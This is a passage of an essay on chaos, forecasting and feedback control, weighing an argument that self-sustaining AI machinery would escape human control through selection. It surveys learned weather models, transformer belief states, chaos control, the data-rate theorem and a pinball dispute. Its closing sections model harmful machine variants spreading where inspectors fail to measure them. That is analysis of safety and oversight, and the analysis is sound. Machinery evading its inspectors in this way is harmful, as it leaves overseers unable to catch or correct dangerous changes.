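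The rounding destroys the slopes, which determine how fast errors grow. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) show that low prediction error on new data does not guarantee the right long-run statistics or Lyapunov exponents. They prove a guarantee for networks that also learn the slopes accurately, assuming that the true path that stays close to the network's path is a typical one.

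Without some such condition, a model with accurate slopes can still get the long-run statistics wrong. The logistic maps with $r = 3.82$ and $r = 3.83$ have very different long-run statistics, yet at any given point their next values differ by at most 0.0025 and their slopes by at most 0.01.

Weather models have similar trouble when they run for longer than they were designed to. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine of them for two simulated years. FourCastNet's values began to grow without limit after about eight days, and GraphCast's after 274 to 470 days, depending on the variable. Pangu-Weather stayed stable but gradually lost the seasonal cycle, probably because it has no input for the date. Aurora and SFNO followed the seasonal cycle for the full two years, with only minor faults high in the atmosphere.

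Aurora's and SFNO's states were about as close to the second most similar day in the training data as to the most similar one, so the models were not replaying old weather. Aurora even produced realistic weather after Lehmann and colleagues replaced its starting state with a picture of a cat. This fits the idea that a chaotic system's long-run distribution doesn't depend on its starting state.

In another test, Lehmann and colleagues started Aurora and ECMWF's learned model from the weather of 1 January but set the date input to 1 June. Within days, the simulated temperatures in East Asia had moved to the June cycle. Real land and sea would take longer to warm because they store heat, so the quick shift suggests that the models use the date as a shortcut to the right season. The date is an excellent summary for predicting the season in an ordinary year, but a model that relies on it so heavily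 could go wrong if the climate changed.

### Which variables a network holds

One way to test what a network has learned is to take a system whose best summary is already known and look for that summary inside the network. This is more direct than scoring the network's forecasts, which doesn't show what it has learned, or measuring how similar it is to other networks, since the content they share may not predict anything.

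*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021) presents a method that takes only raw video frames, estimates how many numbers are needed to describe the system's state, and then searches for a set of that size. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can move chaotically. Its state consists of four numbers, the angle and rotation speed of each arm. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) applies a related method to footage of a real double pendulum and to fluid flowing past a cylinder. For the fluid, three numbers were enough to replace the velocities at every point.

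The fluid result is good evidence for abstractability, at least in a flow that orderly. For the pendulum, the network recovers the whole state of the moving arms rather than a summary that stays predictable despite the chaos, and knowing all four numbers in that state to ordinary precision still isn't enough to predict the motion for long. The choice of variables also isn't unique. The sum and difference of the two angles describe the pendulum as well as the angles themselves do, so two networks could learn equivalent descriptions without either using the variables in a physics textbook.

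Some networks contain a summary that they were not explicitly trained to produce. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from a process with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a process would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol. Someone who judges a machine's hidden running mode by how long it has run does the same thing.

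When a process has three hidden states, the observer's probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle, and for one of the processes the possible points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found that a linear projection of the numbers the network passes from layer to layer closely matched the predicted fractal, and that the match was closer in networks that predicted better.

This is the clearest support here for the claim that good predictors learn the natural summary. The probabilities contain everything in the past that helps to predict the future, much like the causal states of computational mechanics, and the network formed them although it was trained only to predict the next symbol. But the processes were small and artificial. The summary in this case has only two dimensions, though it can take infinitely many values, and a large network modelling a complicated world might have to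 use a cruder one.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) gives the best evidence against the claim. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets until it predicted new ones accurately. They then gave it a little data on a related task, predicting the force on each planet, to see how it would extrapolate. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, its predicted forces should have followed Newton's law of gravity, but the formula they found to fit its predictions was nonsensical.

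A network may not need forces to predict an orbit. If a planet moves in a circle at constant speed and we record its position at equal intervals, each coordinate obeys

$$x_{t+1} = 2\cos(\theta)\,x_t - x_{t-1}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle it covers in one interval. We can work out $\theta$ from a few earlier positions and then predict the whole orbit without any idea of mass or gravity. For this task, $\theta$ and the last two positions are a perfectly good summary, and since the orbit is regular, they stay good for a long time. They would not tell us what happens if the star became twice as heavy.

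A defender of natural abstractions could therefore reply that the training never required Newton's law. Wentworth's claim is about minds with general abilities, and a network that only continues orbits is narrow. This is a fair defence, but anyone who makes it must give up the simpler claim that accurate prediction is enough. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks with a stronger tendency towards the right underlying model did better when retrained on new tasks that depend on it. A wide range of tasks might therefore favour Newton's law, but low error on one task does not show which of several summaries the network has learned.

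## Steering a chaotic system without long-range forecasts

A person can balance a broom upright on one palm for a minute, although nobody could forecast at the start which way it would be leaning at the end. The forecaster has only the first measurements, while the person can keep watching the broom and correcting its lean. A limit on forecasting a system therefore doesn't imply a limit on controlling it, and Ellen's conclusion that nobody could keep self-sustaining AI safe requires a limit on control.

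### Controlling chaos with small corrections

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to turn chaotic motion into regular motion by slightly adjusting a single setting. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, paths that repeat exactly. Without these adjustments, the system passes close to each orbit from time to time, but the orbits are unstable, so it moves away again.

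The controller first observes the uncontrolled system, finds some of the orbits from moments when the motion almost repeats, and chooses the most useful one. This doesn't require the system's equations. A record of one measured quantity is enough to estimate how fast deviations from the orbit grow and how a change in the setting affects them. The controller then waits until the system happens to come close to the chosen orbit. From then on, it measures the deviation once per cycle and changes the setting just enough to cancel it.

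In the logistic map with $r = 4$, for example, a population of exactly 0.75 would stay there. Let $d_t$ be the population's deviation from 0.75 and $p_t$ a small temporary change in $r$. Near the orbit,

$$d_{t+1} \approx \lambda d_t + \mu p_t, \qquad \lambda = -2, \quad \mu = 0.1875$$

so choosing $p_t = -\lambda d_t/\mu$, or about 10.7 times the deviation, makes the next deviation almost zero. If the population is 0.752, raising $r$ to 4.021 for one step brings it to 0.74996. Without the correction it would go to 0.746, then 0.758, and soon be wandering over the whole range again.

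If the controller can make only small corrections, it has to wait longer before it can start. If $r$ can change by at most 1%, the controller can act only when the population is within about 0.004 of 0.75, and the population takes about 360 steps on average to get that close. Halving the allowed change doubles the wait. For the Hénon map, a chaotic system with two variables, a formula derived by Ott and colleagues implies that halving the allowed change makes the wait about 2.3 times as long. When they added random noise, the system stayed near the orbit most of the time but occasionally escaped, and the controller had to wait for it to return. Escapes were rarer when the noise was weaker.

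Chaos can make a system easier to redirect. A small adjustment to a system with a stable cycle only shifts the cycle slightly, whereas in a chaotic system small adjustments let the controller choose among many orbits. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) reports successful experiments with a magnetoelastic ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser, a convection loop and a chemical reaction. With the ribbon, experimenters switched between two orbits at will. Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues extended the method to systems with more dimensions in *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*. But small corrections can hold a system only on an orbit it already has, so if none is acceptable, somebody has to change the system itself.

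### Forecasting only across the delay

Suppose each measurement of the population is off by up to 0.0005. Since errors double at every step, a forecast from one measurement is useless after about ten steps. A controller with the same instrument gets each correction slightly wrong, which leaves a deviation of up to 0.001 at the next step, but it then measures again and corrects that deviation. The population stays within about 0.001 of 0.75 for as long as the controller keeps working, even though it never forecasts more than one step ahead.

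A controller has to forecast further ahead if its measurements arrive late. Claussen and Schuster's *Improved control of delayed measured systems* shows that if the measurements are $\tau$ steps old, the simple rule works only when errors grow by a factor of less than $1 + 1/\tau$ per step. In the logistic example errors double at each step, so the rule fails with a delay of just one step. The remedy is to record recent corrections and use them to calculate where the system is now. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, similarly calculate corrections one or more cycles in advance for systems that move too fast for the original method.

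A measurement error $e$ keeps growing until the correction takes effect, so the controller can keep the deviation below a size $\Delta$ only if

$$|\lambda|^{\tau+1}\, e < \Delta$$

The predictability horizon limits the delay here, not the whole period of control. In the logistic example, with changes in $r$ limited to 1%, the controller can tolerate a delay of one step but not two. Allowing corrections ten times as large would extend the tolerable delay by only about three steps. Claussen and Schuster add that a delay also lengthens the initial wait, because the system has to start much closer to the orbit.

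### How much information control needs

Ellen argues that sensors and actuators are too limited to control the effects of self-sustaining machinery. The data-rate theorem helps make this claim precise. Imagine a system whose errors double at every step, and a controller that can only locate the system within an interval one centimetre wide. After one step the interval is two centimetres wide. A sensor then sends one bit indicating whether the system is in the left or right half, and the controller pushes the system half a centimetre towards the middle. The interval is one centimetre wide again, and this process can repeat forever. If the sensor sends less than one bit per step on average, the interval keeps growing.

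A linear system may have several unstable directions, with deviations in direction $i$ growing by a factor of $|\lambda_i|$ per step. As Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, report, Girish Nair and Robin Evans proved that a controller can stabilise such a system exactly when the channel carries

$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i| \ge 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i| \quad \text{bits per step}$$

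Exactly one bit per doubling leaves no capacity to correct for new disturbances. If random disturbances also move the system by up to a millimetre either way at each step, then with one bit the interval widens by a millimetre per step. With two bits it settles at one millimetre, and with three at a third of a millimetre. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) proves a similar result for linear systems in general. The noise affects the rate needed for a given level of performance, but not the minimum rate for stability.

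A good average data rate may not be enough if the channel is unreliable. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009) studied channels whose capacity varies at random in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*. If the error doubles each time a message is lost, the squared error quadruples. So if losses are independent, the average squared error stays bounded only if fewer than one in four messages is lost, however many bits the others contain.

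The number of bits needed to control a system adds up across its unstable directions. If errors double at every step along a thousand directions, control takes 1,000 bits per step. At a thousand steps a second, that is about as much data as a video call uses. The number of bits also depends on what we want to control. Holding every molecule in a litre of air on a chosen path would be hopeless, since even one bit per molecule per collision comes to more than $10^{32}$ bits per second. But a thermostat can hold the temperature of the air with one bit at a time, by turning a heater on or off, because most of the molecular motion doesn't need controlling.

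Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* that the measurements must also provide information about the unstable directions at least as fast as the theorem requires. A better computer or controller can't make up for measurements that fall short. Even a perfect sensor for one unstable direction doesn't help control another that it can't detect.

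Actuator strength also limits control. If the largest possible push is $U$ per step, a controller can bring back a deviation only if it is smaller than $U/(|\lambda|-1)$. If errors double at each step, a controller that can push by at most a millimetre cannot bring back a system that has drifted more than a millimetre.

These results don't carry over directly to chaotic systems. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that the same formula gives the information rate needed to hold a nonlinear system near an equilibrium, but that stabilising it from any starting state is a fundamentally different problem. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) cautions that a rate calculated from local error growth isn't necessarily the threshold for a nonlinear system. The theorem does clarify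 what it means for sensors and actuators to be "too limited". All of them are limited, so Ellen would have to show that dangerous deviations grow faster than the available measurements and corrections can keep up with.

### The pinball dispute

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) argues that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence. Its example is a ball bouncing among three round disks with a radius of two centimetres, set five centimetres apart. Each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by at least five, so an error the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, grows to at least 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out placing the ball much more precisely than an atom's width, so nobody can predict its path beyond about 12 bounces.

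The calculation holds for a ball that nobody touches. But a player who could measure the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it once per bounce would need to correct errors of only about half a millimetre each time, and these errors would be no larger at the twelfth bounce than at the first. By the data-rate theorem, this takes about 2.3 bits of information per bounce.

Real players can't nudge the ball among the disks like this, but Heninger acknowledges that professionals can win by catching the ball with the flippers, then aiming for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. They mostly avoid the chaotic parts of the table. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill, because players do better by playing where they can predict the ball.

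The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the calculation doesn't show how many points a skilled player can score. The argument would be the same if the limit were 120 bounces instead of 12. A player who keeps returning the ball to the flippers needs to predict only the next shot, and might keep scoring until the machine breaks. Gwern also argued that fast reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can substitute for one another. In a fusion reactor, for example, fast control systems manage a turbulent plasma without forecasting it far ahead.

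Gwern is right that a limit on prediction doesn't establish a limit on skill. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that arguments of this kind would apply equally to people, who often achieve their goals in a chaotic world. AI Impacts itself says that an AI could beat human pinball players by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table. But an AI can avoid chaos only where there are calmer regions. Pinball designers put ramps and flippers on the table, and we can't assume that an ecosystem or an economy has an equivalent.

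### Steering simulated weather

The paths of Lorenz's 1963 equations form a shape like a butterfly's wings, circling in one wing for a while and then crossing to the other at irregular times. In 2022 the atmospheric scientists Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tried to keep one such path, which stood in for the real weather, in a chosen wing. Their controller had only noisy observations of the path and ran several forecasts from slightly different estimates of its present state. Whenever a forecast crossed into the wrong wing, the controller nudged the simulated weather toward a forecast that stayed in the chosen one.

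This kept the path in the chosen wing. With longer forecasts, nudges of less than 3% of the observation error were enough. Smaller nudges need more time to grow, so a controller that uses them has to forecast further ahead. This qualifies another of Gwern's points, that if the flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, another flap could stop one. Such a flap may exist, but finding it would take a forecast far beyond the prediction horizon.

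Sun, Miyoshi and Serge Richard later applied the approach to a 40-variable model by Lorenz and reduced the number of extreme events over 100 simulated years. How well it worked depended on the length of the forecasts, the size and location of the nudges, and the quality and coverage of the observations.

These experiments show that steering can work in simple chaotic models, but not that it would be practical in the real atmosphere. A nudge that is small compared with measurement errors can still take a lot of energy. Changing the temperature of a layer of air a kilometre deep and 100 kilometres on each side by 0.03 degrees would take about 100 gigawatt-hours, or four days' output from a large power station. AI Impacts considers the weather partly controllable, through cloud seeding for example, as long as somebody adjusts the interventions every day.

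### Ellen's inequality and Porter's reply

Ellen accepts that control works through feedback, but says natural selection does too, and through many more effects. A control system can respond only to what its sensors detect and its computers model, and only with the actuators it has. Selection acts on any physical effect that helps a part of the machinery last or multiply, whether or not anybody measures it. Ellen calls this a "fundamental inequality" and says the share of effects under control shrinks as the machinery becomes more complex. He concludes that effects harmful to people would eventually escape control. He says critics would have to show that the forces of selection are simple enough for the machinery to model in order to refute him.

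Mitchell Porter, the commenter who had argued that some minds in some worlds would manage their side effects, thought it would be easy to construct toy worlds where this happens. He asked what made managing side effects impossible for every mind in our world. As an example of lasting restraint, he said that most Hindus in India have long refused to eat cows, despite the obvious benefits. Ellen answered that cows and people need similar environments, while people and machines do not, and that almost all the machines would have to show restraint. Another reader thought Ellen had asserted rather than proved that selection would overwhelm control.

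Ellen's premise is probably true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room while tracking almost none of the effects of the room's molecules. Selection alone doesn't change this. Engineers can detect errors in a terabyte of software without modeling what each error would do, by using a 256-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. There are far more ways to corrupt the file than there are possible checksums, but the chance that a random error leaves the checksum unchanged is about one in $10^{77}$.

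Ellen's objection to redundant safeguards applies to checksums too, because learning machinery is supposed to change. Inspectors would have to tell harmful changes from useful ones, which is much harder. Suppose a harmful variant multiplies by $1+s$ in each generation and inspectors remove a fraction $c$ of its copies. It dies out if

$$(1+s)(1-c) < 1$$

With $s$ at 10%, the inspectors need to remove just over 9% of the copies in each generation. But they may catch some variants less often than others, and those variants will spread faster, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. This seems to me the most persuasive version of Ellen's case, because selection would then favour what the controllers fail to measure.

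To decide between Ellen and Porter, researchers would have to measure how fast harmful variants spread, what fraction the inspectors catch, how often new variants arise that they can't detect, and how long they take to respond. They could begin with populations of self-copying programs that are free to change, monitored by inspectors of varying ability. If better inspection kept harmful variants rare even as the programs became more complex, that would support Porter. If harmful variants kept escaping detection however good the inspection was, or escaped more often as complexity grew, that would support Ellen. The test would leave out the physical side effects of mines and factories, which are central to Ellen's argument.

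### Where feedback fails

Feedback can't correct a variable that nobody measures. Chlorofluorocarbons depleted the ozone layer for decades while nobody was checking for damage. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the gases, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. Governments didn't need to forecast the damage before it began, because it grew slowly and was largely reversible.

The faster a problem grows, the less time controllers have to correct it. If a problem doubles every week and becomes irreversible at a thousand times its smallest detectable size, then by the horizon formula the controllers have about ten weeks to detect it, decide what to do and correct it. Sensors ten times as sensitive would add just over three weeks.

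Some events leave no time for correction. Once a pinball has fallen between the flippers, measuring its position again doesn't help. If a single event with no detectable warning could cause human extinction, feedback couldn't prevent it, and safety would depend on limits set in advance, like a casino's cap on bets.
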